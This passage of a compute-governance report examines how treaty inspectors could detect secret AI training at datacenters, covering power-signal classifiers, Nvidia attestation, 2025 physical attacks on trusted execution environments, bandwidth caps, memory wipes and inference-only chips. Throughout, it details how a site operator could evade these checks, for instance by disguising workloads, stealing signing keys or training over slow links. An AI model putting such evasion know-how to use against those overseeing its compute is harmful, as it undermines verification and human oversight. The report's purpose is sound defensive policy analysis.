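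Inspectors could also wait for repeated alarms, but how much this helps depends on why the classifier makes mistakes. If errors occur at random across windows, a rack that does no training will have about 88 false alarms a day and hardly ever more than 130. A rack used for one hour of training would have about 200, so a limit of 130 alarms a day would separate the two very well. If the errors instead come from particular workloads that resemble training, the same racks will set off the alarm all day. In the extreme case, about 31 racks that do no training would be flagged in every window.

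The second case is probably closer to the truth, because a server often does similar work for hours. Inspectors can at least investigate such a workload once, add it to the labeled samples and refit the classifier.

### Who controls the sensors

The readings inside the chip take almost no effort to collect, but software under the operator's control reads them out and could invent values or replay an old recording. Rahman and Tajdari's results therefore hold only if the hardware protects and signs the readings, and if inspectors can confirm that nobody has replaced the monitoring program. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) explores what inspectors could learn without trusting the chip or its host computer. They would run small test computations and infer from delays how heavily the chip is in use. This gives statistical signs of activity but falls short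 of showing that the activity is training.

An inspecting party can use its own power meter to help check the chip's readings. Rahman and Tajdari compared meter and chip readings on a desktop computer. During ordinary AI and scientific work, the computer drew 68 to 80 watts more than the chip reported. Under four of the disguises, the gap was 180 to 230 watts because those disguises kept the CPU busy.

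Fast probes on individual chips give more detail, but the example site would need 72,000 of them, and they might record too much. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that used physical signals to recover model parameters, and another that reconstructed users' text. An operator would have good reason to insist on slower sampling, which may not reduce accuracy much, since Gargiulo and Kulp still achieved about 95% at 38,000 samples a second.

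The classifier is also sensitive, because knowing how it works can help an operator evade it. When Rahman and Tajdari designed disguises with full knowledge of an earlier version, up to 94% of the training escaped detection. But an operator will want to examine any software that inspectors install in its building. A reasonable compromise might be to run the classifier off site and send it only slow power readings.

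### New hardware and reinforcement learning

Accuracy stays high on unfamiliar Nvidia chips if the classifier was trained on enough different types. Rahman and Tajdari left out one type of chip at a time and got at least 99.4% accuracy on the missing type, though only for undisguised work. A classifier fitted on a single consumer chip often scored below 50% on datacenter chips. Rahman and Tajdari did not test chips from other makers, such as Google or Huawei, or servers that handle many users at once, as the example site's servers do all day. The site's real false-alarm rate could therefore be quite different from 3.06%.

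Neither they nor Gargiulo and Kulp list reinforcement learning among their workloads. Reinforcement learning may be hard to detect even if nobody is hiding it, because a short update after a long stretch of inference resembles the pattern on which both classifiers did worst. If the updates happen on other chips, the rack that generates the attempts does only inference, so power readings can't reveal its part in the training.

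### Screening racks for closer checks

MIRI warns that indirect methods are hard to make robust against an adversary, so inspectors shouldn't treat an alarm as proof of a violation or its absence as proof of compliance. They can still use alarms to decide where to look first. Suppose one of the 1,000 racks is secretly being used for training, and the classifier flags it along with 31 racks that are not. Each alarm has about a 3% chance of being right, which is far too low to justify an accusation. But if inspectors checked the flagged racks in random order, for example by re-running some of their recorded work, they would find the one used for training after about 16 checks on average, compared with 500 without alarms. They should also check some unflagged racks at random, because an operator who understands the classifier will try to train where it raises no alarm.

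## Asking the chips: secure hardware and attestation reports

In remote attestation, a chip signs its reports with a private key that its owner can't reach, so that the operator can't alter the chip's readings. Recent datacenter chips already do this as part of confidential computing, which uses trusted execution environments to protect data and code while a processor works on them.

Vendors designed confidential computing for cloud customers, such as a hospital that rents chips and wants proof that the cloud company's staff can't read its patient records. The technology therefore treats the machine's owner as a possible attacker, which seems close to what a treaty needs. Much of the difficulty comes from who chooses the software. The hospital chooses what runs on its rented chips, so it knows what the software is for, whereas an inspecting party would be checking software that the operator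 chose.

### How a chip proves what it has loaded

Nvidia introduced confidential computing with its Hopper generation of chips, which includes the H100. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, a white paper from the company, describe most of the process:

1. During manufacture, Nvidia fuses a key into the chip that establishes its identity. A chain of certificates links that key to the company.
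2. When the chip starts, it checks that Nvidia has signed its firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware, and refuses to load anything else. It also records measurements, which are hashes of what it loaded. Nvidia calls this a secure and measured boot. Nobody can then change the firmware until the next reset.
3. The party that wants a report sends a nonce, a random number for one-time use. The chip includes the nonce with its measurements and signs the result. An old report would contain the wrong nonce, so the operator can't replay one.
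4. Checking software confirms that the certificates are valid and that Nvidia hasn't revoked them, then checks the signature and the nonce. Finally, it compares the measurements with reference values, the hashes that Nvidia publishes for each version of its driver and firmware.

The program that gives the AI chip its work starts on an ordinary processor (CPU), so the chip's report doesn't cover it and the CPU has to produce a report as well. H100 and Blackwell chips need a CPU with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, two technologies that isolate a virtual machine (a software-defined computer) from the rest of the server. The driver inside the virtual machine and the firmware on the AI chip agree on a secret session key and encrypt what they send each other. Programs can use the AI chip only after attestation succeeds.

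Intel describes a setup in which its own service verifies one of the two halves and Nvidia's service verifies the other. Nvidia's service returns its result in a signed token that other software can check.

Cloud customers use the joint result to decide whether to release a secret. Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a design in which the model arrives at the datacenter encrypted, and a key server elsewhere sends the key only if the evidence from the CPU and AI chip meets its policy. An inspecting party could run such a key server, so that an approved model would work only inside approved software. This would protect the approved model from misuse, but it wouldn't stop secret training, because an operator training its own model doesn't need the key.

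### From single chips to whole racks

Nvidia's white paper first appeared in July 2023, for early access, and the general-access version followed in February 2024. In Hopper systems, a single virtual machine can control up to eight AI chips, but the traffic between them is unencrypted. Blackwell chips encrypt that traffic too, but the limit is still eight chips.

The example site has 72 chips in each rack. Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell racks use its Grace CPU, and an Nvidia comparison lists confidential computing on Grace as "NA". If the site uses these racks, it can't produce the joint report, even though its AI chips are recent.

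The next generation, Rubin, removes this obstacle. Its Vera CPU supports confidential computing, and Nvidia describes the Vera Rubin rack as its first rack-scale trusted execution environment. According to VentureBeat, the rack encrypts every connection across 72 AI chips and 36 CPUs. Nvidia says it is now in full production. At a site with 72,000 of these AI chips, inspectors could deal with 1,000 protected racks instead of 9,000 protected groups of eight chips.

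The feature is also spreading commercially. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists 11 cloud providers that are adopting Nvidia's confidential computing, including Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave, though they may not use it on every chip.

### What a valid report proves

Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists everything that a check of an AI chip can return. The current version has 31 detailed entries, including the chip's model and unique identifier, its driver and firmware versions, the state of its certificates, and whether the nonce and measurements match. Inspectors can also see whether secure boot and the debugging features are on.

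None of these entries describes the workload. Nvidia advertises attestation for training models on sensitive data as well as for inference, and says customers can move any model into a protected environment without changing its code. A chip being used for a forbidden training run would therefore pass as easily as one running inference for customers.

The CPU's half of the evidence helps more, because it can identify the software in the virtual machine. An inspecting party that has examined an inference program and knows its hash can recognize that program in the report. A complete report thus establishes that a genuine chip, with known firmware, was connected to a machine that had loaded known code. Several of the questions that matter for a treaty remain open:

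| Question | Answer from the report | What inspectors would need to add |
|---|---|---|
| Is this a genuine chip of a known type? | Yes, if its key is still secret | Protection against tampering |
| Which program did the virtual machine load? | Yes, from the CPU's evidence | A copy of the program to examine |
| Is the program training a model? | No | Approved code that can only do inference |
| Was the chip in this mode all month? | No | A log without gaps |
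| How much work did the chip do? | No | A signed count of operations |
| Are there other chips in the building? | No | An inventory and a physical search |

The limitation in the last row applies to every kind of chip report. Inspectors can use unique identifiers to count the chips that respond, but they can't count chips that the operator never connected to the system, because those chips send no reports.

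### Adding approved code, a log and a count

The most direct way to get evidence about training from an attestation report is to approve the inference program itself. Both parties would examine its source code, build it and record the hash. The program would check the parameters against the list of approved models when it loaded them, and would have no function for changing them afterwards. It would also have to reject any extra code from the operator, because a program that runs arbitrary code could train a model even if it were labelled an inference program.

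Developers often update inference software to make it faster, and each update would change the software's hash and require another review. An attestation report also can't show that the code is free of errors. Nvidia says its architecture doesn't protect against vulnerabilities in the application, so an operator who found a flaw in the approved program might make it do something else without changing its hash.

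The log has to cover the time between reports, because an operator could pass a check at noon, restart the machine with training software, and switch back before the next check. Nvidia's design allows a fairly simple remedy, because the session keys disappear when the virtual machine shuts down or the AI chip resets, and in the current modes only one virtual machine has access to the chip. The approved program could create a secret number when it starts and use it to sign an entry every few minutes. If the number is still the same a month later, and the program has kept its original session with the chip, no other program can have used the chip during that month.

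Each entry should also contain the hash of the one before it, so that the operator can't remove an entry later. Honest operators will still have gaps in their logs, because machines crash and need maintenance. If the example site's chips were outside the log for 1% of a year, the missing time would equal 720 chips running all year. Inspectors would need other evidence for those hours, such as power readings showing that the machines were off.

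A count of operations would then show whether the recorded inference accounts for the chip's work. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token. If the trillion-parameter model at the example site uses all its parameters for each token, a rack that processes a billion tokens in a day should perform about 2 × 10²¹ operations. A signed total of 3 × 10²¹ would leave a third of the work unexplained. Some of the difference could be innocent, such as work repeated after an error, so the two parties would have to agree on a margin.

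Nvidia disables the chip's performance counters in its full confidential mode. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that an attacker could use the counters to infer what the chip is doing. Inspectors want to infer the same thing, though they need far less detail than an engineer does. A signed hourly total from the counters might give inspectors enough information without revealing too much to an attacker, but Nvidia would have to add this feature. The same mode limits outside management systems to basic data about the card's health, so workload classifiers may also lose some of the readings they use.

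### Logging the parameters themselves

The parameter snapshots that Shavit proposed in 2023 would be a more direct check for training. Inspectors would pick a random sample of chips and retrieve the slices of the model that each chip's firmware had saved.

To explain these snapshots, the operator would keep a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and the parameters at intermediate points. It would match the hash of each snapshot to the hash of a transcript. The two sides would then verify, without exposing the transcript's secrets, that repeating the training would very probably lead to that snapshot and that no other valid transcript could have produced it. Accounting for its training runs in this way would be part of how the operator showed that none of them was forbidden.

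The scheme is much simpler at a site where all training is forbidden. There would be no transcripts, because every snapshot should exactly match a slice of an approved model. A series of slightly different snapshots would be strong evidence of training.

Suppose the operator of the example site secretly trains on 720 chips for one hour a day, and each chip saves one snapshot a day at a moment the operator can't predict. Each snapshot has only a 1 in 24 chance of falling within that hour, but over 90 days, each of the 720 chips has a 98% chance of logging at least one snapshot of the training. Inspectors who picked about 300 of the site's 72,000 chips at random would have a 95% chance of including at least one of the 720. Inspectors could therefore detect a sustained run from infrequent snapshots, but they could easily miss a short fine-tuning job.

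The firmware would need to record enough of the memory that an operator couldn't keep an approved model in one part and train another in the rest. Shavit also relied on hardware to attest that the firmware was genuine, so an operator who could forge that attestation could forge the snapshots too. He presented the design as a set of open problems rather than something ready to build. One of them, how to prove that a training record is authentic, wouldn't arise at an inference-only site.

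### A second processor to guard the first

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would put a separate "guarantee processor" on the same device as the AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes this processor as making verifiable claims about the chip's past and future behavior. For example, it might certify that the chip ran only listed models last month, or that it will not run any others in the future, which ordinary attestation can't guarantee.

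Aarne and Petrie expect an international body to start with existing technology as a stopgap, but doubt that commercial designs would be good enough in the long run. Companies build security features for lower stakes and hurry to release each new chip, and their customers are usually poor judges of security. The features are also often closely tied to the rest of the manufacturer's design, which makes it hard for governments to have other manufacturers copy them. Aarne and Petrie would prefer an open design that experts from all sides examine, or a new one that rival countries develop together, justifying each design choice.

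If the countries can't cooperate that closely, each of two blocs could supply its own guarantee processor, built to the same specification. All the data would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Each bloc could then trust the pair without trusting the other's processor. Both would still need to trust the enclosure around the circuit that compares the outputs, perhaps by putting one enclosure inside another. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this duplication might raise the overhead from, say, 5% to 10% of the cost of the AI chip, and they think the proposal could still be viable at that level. The figures are illustrative, since nobody has priced a finished design.

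Production would also need oversight. Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing perhaps one finished device in 1,000, including taking detailed images of the chip and checking whether it disables itself when someone tampers with it. If an attacker slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, this testing would have a 63% chance of catching at least one. With 720 compromised devices, or 1% of the example site, the chance would be 51%. Raising that to 95% would require testing about one device in 240, or 300 devices for a site of this size. That seems affordable next to the cost of 72,000 chips, even if testing destroys the devices.

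Lucid Computing's approach is much closer to current practice. The startup produces its reports inside the trusted execution environments of existing processors, so it doesn't have to wait for a new kind of chip. But its evidence can be no more trustworthy than those environments.

### The physical attacks of 2025

In the autumn of 2025, researchers published three ways to defeat trusted execution environments using physical access to a server and fairly simple equipment.

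Battering RAM broke Intel's SGX, an older relative of TDX, and AMD's SEV-SNP. The attack used a device that cost $50, according to SecurityWeek's *Battering RAM Attack Breaks Intel and AMD Security Tech With $50 Device*, and it also broke SEV's attestation on fully patched systems. The researchers who built the device had got past earlier AMD protections with $10 of equipment. Another team's attack, WireTap, targeted SGX. Both 2025 attacks worked only on servers with an older type of memory, DDR4, which in Intel's range meant third-generation Xeon processors, according to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025).

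The TEE.fail attack extended the problem to current servers with DDR5 memory. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue used it to extract secret keys from both Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, the two technologies that Nvidia requires for its Hopper and Blackwell chips. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* reported that the equipment cost under $1,000. The affected Intel products were fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons and the Xeon 6. In some cases the researchers extracted the keys that sign attestation reports, which they said came from "fully updated machines in trusted status" (The Hacker News, 2025). With those keys, an attacker could defeat Nvidia's attestation and run AI workloads without any of the protections.

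The vendors replied that their products were never meant to resist such attacks. Intel said TEE.fail didn't change its position that they were out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) said the company planned no mitigations, for the same reason. After Battering RAM, Intel had pointed to an extra memory encryption feature in some Xeons and urged customers to protect their machines physically. The researchers confirmed that no software or firmware update could fix the problem.

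Nvidia's position is less clear. Nertney and Mandakolathur list protection against "basic physical attacks" among the company's goals but exclude "sophisticated" ones. An attack that costs less than $1,000 seems basic, but Nvidia leaves protecting the CPU's memory to Intel and AMD, which exclude all physical attacks.

### When the attacker owns the building

The vendors' exclusion makes some sense in a commercial cloud. A rogue technician might attack a server, but the cloud company employs guards and would lose customers if its staff stole their data. Under a treaty, the suspected cheat owns the building and can order its engineers to work on a server for as long as it likes. Inspectors therefore have to worry mainly about the case that vendors leave out.

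The purpose of the attack also changes. A thief in a cloud datacenter wants to read a customer's data, but the operator of an inspected site can already read its own. The operator would want the signing key, which it could use to forge the log, the count of operations and the report on the approved code.

Inspectors can limit the damage from a stolen key by registering a separate key for every machine and rejecting reports that use the wrong one. The stolen key would then work only for the machine it came from. Aarne and Petrie similarly point out that breaking rules on AI development would require compromising a large number of chips, while stealing a powerful model might require only one. To hide training on 1% of the example site, the operator would have to tamper with ten racks, which contain 360 CPUs in the Rubin generation. The equipment would be cheap enough, but tampering with that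 many CPUs unnoticed would be much harder if the racks were protected by seals and cameras that the inspecting party trusted.

The published attacks don't apply directly to Rubin racks, because these use Nvidia's Vera CPU and a different form of memory, but this is weak reassurance. Battering RAM's inventors expected that a more advanced device might work on DDR5 because nobody had fixed the underlying weakness, and within weeks another attack, TEE.fail, worked on DDR5. Vera is also new, so outside researchers have had little time to look for faults in it.

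### Whether rivals would accept the reports

Supporters of chip-level reports can point to their low cost and precision. On hardware that supports confidential computing, an operator needs no new devices, and Nvidia claims that its latest racks perform almost as well with the feature turned on. Because a hash match is exact, approved code should trigger far fewer false alarms than it would with a classifier that reads power and memory signals. Even an imperfect report makes cheating harder, because an operator who could have edited a reading in software now has to open the machine.

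Between rival states, the greatest difficulty may be dependence on a single vendor. Nvidia creates the keys, issues the certificates and maintains the central repository of reference values. Nvidia's *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* labels checking through the company's own cloud service the "most secure" option. An inspecting party could run checking software itself, but it would still compare Nvidia's measurements with Nvidia's reference values. Cankaya's doubt that rival states would trust a commercial vendor applies to each of these steps. An American inspector at a site full of Huawei chips would have the same problem with Huawei.

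Outsiders also have trouble examining the system. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study that tried to reconstruct how Nvidia's confidential computing works, calls it proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. On Nvidia's developer forum, a user who had read the source code of the checking tools still had to ask a question to which a treaty inspector would need a firm answer: *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*

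A chip that both sides designed would address these objections, but it would take years to develop and then install. Nvidia needed about two and a half years to go from early access on single chips to announcing a protected rack, and it was extending its own product without negotiating with anyone. Nvidia may also resist the more ambitious designs. It has said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", and a guarantee processor that can refuse to run a workload could look a lot like a kill switch to the country that bought the chip. Aarne and Petrie share some of this worry, since a deliberate flaw in a licensing mechanism could let one bloc restrict another's chips.

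Shavit distinguished between a government that oversees its own companies and states that check each other. Chip reports suit the first case much better. A regulator can send staff to inspect the racks, punish a company for tampering and, in the United States at least, call Nvidia's engineers to explain their code. It could require approved inference software on Rubin racks without waiting for new chips. A rival state has none of these powers, so it would need independent evidence that the machines were intact and that their reports matched what they did.

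## Restricting the hardware so that large-scale training becomes impractical

Inspectors can use power readings and signed chip reports to learn what the chips are doing, but an operator who owns the building may be able to falsify both. The two sides can instead agree to change the equipment so that large-scale training would take far too long, whatever software the operator loads. Inspectors then mainly have to confirm that a cable is missing or that a device still limits network traffic. This is much easier than judging what a program does, and it reveals almost nothing about the operator's model or customers.

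Unplugging cables is the quickest of these changes and might take months. Proving that a rack's memory holds no hidden data requires software that engineers are still testing, and replacing today's chips with ones that can't train would probably take years.

### Removing the backend network

At the example site, the backend carries 3.6 TB/s per rack. If the operator sends gradients at one byte per number, the gradient of a trillion-parameter model is 1 TB and takes about 0.3 seconds to send. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* uses a lower figure of about 400 GB/s for the links between racks, which gives 2.5 seconds. Both times are short compared with a training step of about 10 seconds.

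Text inference can do without the backend as long as each rack holds a full copy of the model. This is realistic for a trillion-parameter model, since AMD lists up to 31 TB of fast memory for its newest 72-chip rack. Operators who process prompts on one rack and generate replies on another would have to reorganize their software and would probably lose some efficiency.

Removing the backend isn't enough, because the frontend can carry gradients too. *Memory Wipes*, by Amodo's samdorey, gives the speed of a regular datacenter link as 400 gigabits per second (50 GB/s). At that speed, a single link would move the gradient in 20 seconds and make training only about three times slower. A rack with several such links would lose even less time.

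The frontend therefore needs a bandwidth cap. At 10 MB/s per rack, sending the same gradient takes 28 hours, about as long as 10,000 training steps. The essay suggests replacing the fast cables with copper ones that run at internet speeds, around 100 MB/s, or fitting simple devices that verify a limit as low as 100 KB/s. Its author thinks governments could do either securely with a year of lead time.

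These limits apply only between racks. The links inside a rack are part of a dense copper backplane that would be hard to modify, so each rack's 72 chips could still train a model together at high speed. At the speed assumed for the example site, one rack would need 44 years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. But it could fine-tune a model in far less time, and no limit on traffic outside the rack would prevent that. A cap on that traffic can therefore support a rule against large training runs, but it can't enforce a ban on all training.

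An operator could also plug the cables back in, so inspectors would need seals, cameras or frequent visits. However, a large training run needs fast links between hundreds of racks, and those are harder to hide than a software change.

### Text fits under the cap but video may not

The essay estimates ordinary text traffic from Google's figures. In late 2025, Google had AI chips equivalent to about 3 million Nvidia H100s and processed 480 trillion text tokens a month. This works out to roughly 6,000 tokens a second, or about 20 KB/s, for a rack with the computing power of 100 H100s. A cap of 10 MB/s allows about 500 times as much.

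A cap of 100 KB/s is only five times the average, which could be too low. Google also uses its chips for training and other work, so a rack that only serves users would handle more text than the average. At the top speed that Sarbakysh and Moskvin gave for current hardware, a 72-chip rack could produce or consume 1.4 MB/s of tokens, 14 times the 100 KB/s cap. The two sides would probably have to measure a site's busiest hours before they chose a cap.

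Video is a bigger problem because a compressed high-definition stream takes about 5 megabits per second. Sixteen streams would fill a 10 MB/s cap, and not even one would fit under 100 KB/s. Incoming video matters as much as outgoing video, because some AI agents watch a computer screen and future models may control robots from camera feeds. Raising the incoming limit to allow for this video would also make it easier to bring new parameters into the rack. The simplest solution may be to handle video in separate racks that inspectors check more closely in other ways.

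### Training over slow links

The 10,000-fold slowdown assumes that the racks exchange a full gradient after every step. Researchers have developed methods that communicate much less, mostly for training models on computers in different places. In DiLoCo, a method from Google, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the groups merge their changes. The essay cites Google results in which the copies synchronized about 2,000 times less often with little loss of performance. SparseLoCo, a related method, also compresses the changes heavily before sending them.

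The most relevant public test is the pretraining of Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters. Its developers used SparseLoCo to train 20 copies of the model, which exchanged updates every 30 steps. Compression made each update 146 times smaller than it would be at four bytes per parameter.

Those figures give an update of 4 TB ÷ 146, or 27 GB, for the example site's trillion parameters. Sending it at 10 MB/s takes 46 minutes. The 30 steps of computation take only 5 minutes, so the whole cycle takes 51 minutes, and training is about ten times slower than over fast links. The table assumes that the chips wait while the data moves.

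| Cap per rack | Full gradient every step (1 TB) | Slowdown | Compressed update every 30 steps (27 GB) | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MB/s | 28 hours | 10,000-fold | 46 minutes | 10-fold |
| 100 KB/s | 116 days | 1,000,000-fold | 76 hours | 900-fold |

A tenfold slowdown is below the 19-fold break-even point for an undeclared share of 5%, and far below the 1,000-fold target for a share of 0.1%. In theory, the lower cap almost reaches the 1,000-fold target.

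This estimate is based on a single model, so the real slowdown could be quite different. Covenant-72B is 14 times smaller than the example model. Its training used 20 copies, whereas the example site would have 1,000, and each added copy helps less because the copies partly learn the same things. Its performance is supposedly close to that of Llama 2 70B, a Meta model from 2023, but without a comparison against the same model trained over fast links, it is hard to tell how much the method lowers quality. The calculation also counts only the data a rack sends. Each rack would have to receive the combined changes of the other 999 too, and these could be much larger than one compressed update.

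All of this suggests that ten is too low. But developers with fast networks have had little reason to make training work over very slow ones, and a cap would give them a reason. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, lists distributed training as a possible cause. A treaty that relied on a cap would therefore need regular reviews of the research. Reinforcement learning also needs much less communication than pretraining, so the essay concludes that caps alone are not enough.

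### Proving that a memory is full of random numbers

A rack under a cap could still train slowly by itself for weeks and store what it learned. A memory wipe removes whatever the rack has accumulated and returns it to a known state. Inspectors can't simply ask the machine to erase itself, because a dishonest machine could report success and keep the data. They ask it to prove instead that its memory is full of something harmless:

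1. The machine restarts with a minimal operating system that takes up as little memory as possible.
2. The inspecting party sends a random seed. From this short number, the machine calculates a very long series of values and writes them into every memory location it can reach.
3. The inspecting party asks for the contents of locations chosen at random, and sets a deadline for each answer.
4. If the answers are correct and on time, the machine must have stored the values, which leaves no room for anything else.
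5. The machine loads an approved model, which inspectors compare with the operator's commitment.

The deadline is essential. Without it, the machine could keep hidden data in part of its memory and recalculate the missing values whenever someone asked for them. samdorey describes a way to make this recalculation slow. Each value is a hash of its own location number n and of several values that came before it:

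value(n) = hash(n, earlier value 1, earlier value 2, …)

The machine would have to rebuild other values before it could rebuild a missing one. Let γ be the smallest number of hashes needed to rebuild one missing value, and let q be the number that a cheat can calculate before the deadline. The proof works if q < γ. Amodo's processor calculated 40.9 million hashes a second, so q is 40,900 with a deadline of one millisecond. Amodo set γ at 65,536.

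That leaves a margin of only 1.6, so a somewhat faster processor could defeat the test. A larger γ would widen the margin but slow the wipe. Amodo also uses different hash functions for the memory beside the AI chips and for the CPU's memory, each suited to the processor that calculates it. This makes it harder for the AI chips and the CPU to help each other cheat.

The device could also get help from another machine. According to *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019), research on secure erasure commonly assumes that the device gets no outside help during the test. That assumption is unsafe in a datacenter, where a message can reach a neighboring machine in microseconds, well within a one-millisecond deadline. Inspectors would have to disconnect the rack first or wipe all connected machines at once. The same applies to the disks and servers inside a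 rack, since wiping them one after another would let the operator move data between them.

The inspecting party doesn't have to check many locations. The essay argues that a wipe should cover more than 99.99% of a rack's memory, because a hidden 1 GB model would fill only 0.005% of the memory in a rack of 100 chips with 192 GB each. By the sampling formula used for records, 30,000 correct answers give 95% confidence that the machine has filled at least 99.99% of its memory. At 32 bytes each, these answers total less than a megabyte. Calculating the correct values for comparison takes longer, but the inspecting party can do this before the test or while the machine is still filling its memory.

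### How long a wipe takes

Amodo started with a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer the size of a credit card. Amodo's program wiped more than 1,900 MB of the 2 GB of memory and all of an attached drive. This showed that the procedure works, but up to 5% of the memory may have remained untouched, far more than the essay's limit of 0.01%.

Engineers at Amodo then tested the method on a server with Nvidia H200 chips. The machine spends most of the time calculating values that it then discards, because a stored value that is easy to recalculate would not prove that the memory had been wiped. In an early configuration, the machine had to calculate 2,084 values for every one it stored, and wiping 130 GiB of memory would have taken 61 hours. Dividing the memory into small chunks, each with its own series of values, made the process much faster. Scaling up the test results gives an estimate of about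 43 minutes to wipe the volatile memory of a server with Nvidia's newer GB200 chips. A whole rack should take about the same time if its servers work in parallel.

Disks take far longer. Amodo's 1 TB drive had an advertised write speed of 4,000 MB/s, but it slowed sharply after about 12 GiB. It averaged 160 MiB/s and took 1 hour and 35 minutes to fill. At that rate, a GB200 system with 15 TB of storage would need more than 24 hours. The estimate is based on one drive, and writing to several in parallel might cut the time considerably.

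Operators could avoid the delay by keeping disks out of the racks, an option that Amodo plans to study. The racks would then load approved models from shared storage. That storage would need its own checks, because an operator could keep training checkpoints there.

samdorey expects the operating system and drivers to leave less than 1 GiB that a wipe can't reach. If that holds for a whole rack with 31 TB of fast memory, it would meet the 99.99% requirement, but Amodo hasn't demonstrated this on such a rack. Network switches have memory too, and the company still lists how to wipe them as an open question.

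### Choosing how often to wipe

Wipes and caps work better together because, between two wipes, a rack can gain only the training progress made on its own chips and the data that arrives through the capped link. The table shows how much new data could arrive between wipes and what share of working time a 43-minute wipe would take.

| Time between wipes | New data at 10 MB/s | New data at 100 KB/s | Time lost to wiping |
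|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 3 GB | 30 MB | 90% |
| 1 hour | 36 GB | 360 MB | 42% |
| 4 hours | 144 GB | 1.4 GB | 15% |
| 1 day | 864 GB | 8.6 GB | 3% |

The essay calls for wipes every few minutes, and Amodo's method is much too slow for that. Less frequent wipes could still be useful under a tight cap. The main risk described in the essay is that an operator sends newly trained pieces of a model, each about 3 GB, to racks that are supposed to run only approved models. At 100 KB/s, each piece would take about 8 hours to arrive, so a wipe every 4 hours would interrupt the transfer. Shorter intervals would protect against smaller pieces, although the author knows of no work that has split a strong model into pieces of a few megabytes without losing performance.

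Reloading the approved model after each wipe requires an exception to the cap, since transferring 1 TB at 10 MB/s would take 28 hours. A single 50 GB/s link would take 20 seconds, but it could deliver a forbidden model just as quickly. The link would therefore need a device, trusted by both sides, that lets through only files whose hashes match those of an approved model.

### Accounting for memory and computation

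Wiping interrupts the service, so inspectors might prefer to show that the approved work already fills the machine. The essay calls this proof of memory or proof of work. Inspectors re-run a sample of the recorded requests on a separate machine, measure how much memory or computing time the requests need, and compare the total with what the operator's racks can provide. The operator can secretly use only the capacity that the approved work does not account for.

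The essay's target of explaining more than 95% of memory use leaves less than 5% unexplained, or about 1.6 TB for a rack with 31 TB of fast memory. Standard training of a trillion-parameter model wouldn't fit in that space, because it needs 8 TB for the optimizer's averages, 2 TB for gradients and at least 1 TB for the parameters. A second copy of the model would fit, along with some of users' keys and values, so the operator could still do a little secret inference.

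Memory is probably easier to account for than computation. Yuan and Long (2026) report in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* that a GPU uses only a single-digit percentage of its arithmetic capacity while a language model writes replies. A compliant server might therefore have more than 90% of its possible operations unaccounted for, and more at night when demand is low. Inspectors would have to work out how much of that capacity could really be used by a hidden program, which would compete with the approved one for memory. Empty memory is simpler because the server can fill it with random numbers and answer challenges while it keeps serving users.

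When the essay first appeared, it said that memory wipes might be impractical and that proofs of work or memory were probably practical but had many snags. Nobody had built a prototype of any measure that met the proposed thresholds. The essay still predicted that frequent wipes, 95% accounting or sufficiently accurate recomputation of outputs would each make training with current algorithms infeasible. It estimated that developing new algorithms to get around these measures would take at least a year, unless AI systems did much of the research.

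In a later note, the author was more hopeful. After further thought and conversations, they considered it feasible to develop these measures at short notice and expected prototypes of some within a few months. The note lists proof of memory and output recomputation, but not memory wipes, as probably workable, which fits Amodo's results.

### Chips designed only for inference

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper on a "hardwired pause". Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. This could stop the training of new frontier models for about ten years while people kept using existing ones. Two of the researchers, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained the plan in Nautilus' *There is Still Time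 to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Holliday said that an inference-only chip would restrict certain operations that training requires, and could also block any model that hadn't passed safety tests from running.

Designers could slow training by giving chips less arithmetic capacity. If a GPU uses less than a tenth of its arithmetic capacity while writing replies, a chip with a tenth of the capacity could write them about as fast but would train roughly ten times more slowly. Yuan and Long argue for a similar shift on economic grounds, because buyers who need the memory in today's GPUs must also pay for arithmetic they don't need. However, reading a prompt uses arithmetic about as heavily as training does, so long prompts would take much longer to process. A tenfold slowdown would also achieve little without slow links.

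Chips sold for inference don't necessarily make large-scale training impractical. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) lists Amazon's Inferentia2, Qualcomm's AI200 and Groq's first chip as inference products, and describes Google's Ironwood and Amazon's Trainium2 and Trainium3 as suitable for both training and inference. These labels mostly describe what a chip does well, and a chip sold for inference may still be able to train, because the backward pass consists largely of the same matrix multiplications as the forward pass. However, a small memory can make training very awkward. Groq's chip has only 230 MB, so the 11 TB needed for standard training of the example model would fill the memory of about 48,000 chips.

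The most restrictive design builds the parameters of one approved model into the chip's circuits, where nobody can update them. *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, a Mint article by three of the working paper's authors, says that model-specific chips already exist but make little economic sense while developers keep replacing their models. A pause would make them more attractive, because a chip wouldn't be out of date within months.

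The startup Taalas is the main commercial example. According to Turing Post, it raised $169 million in early 2026 and was demonstrating a product that turns a specific model into hardware. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) repeats a claim that the company's HC1 chip achieves ten times the performance of a GPU. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025), by researchers in China, proposes a similar chip to save energy.

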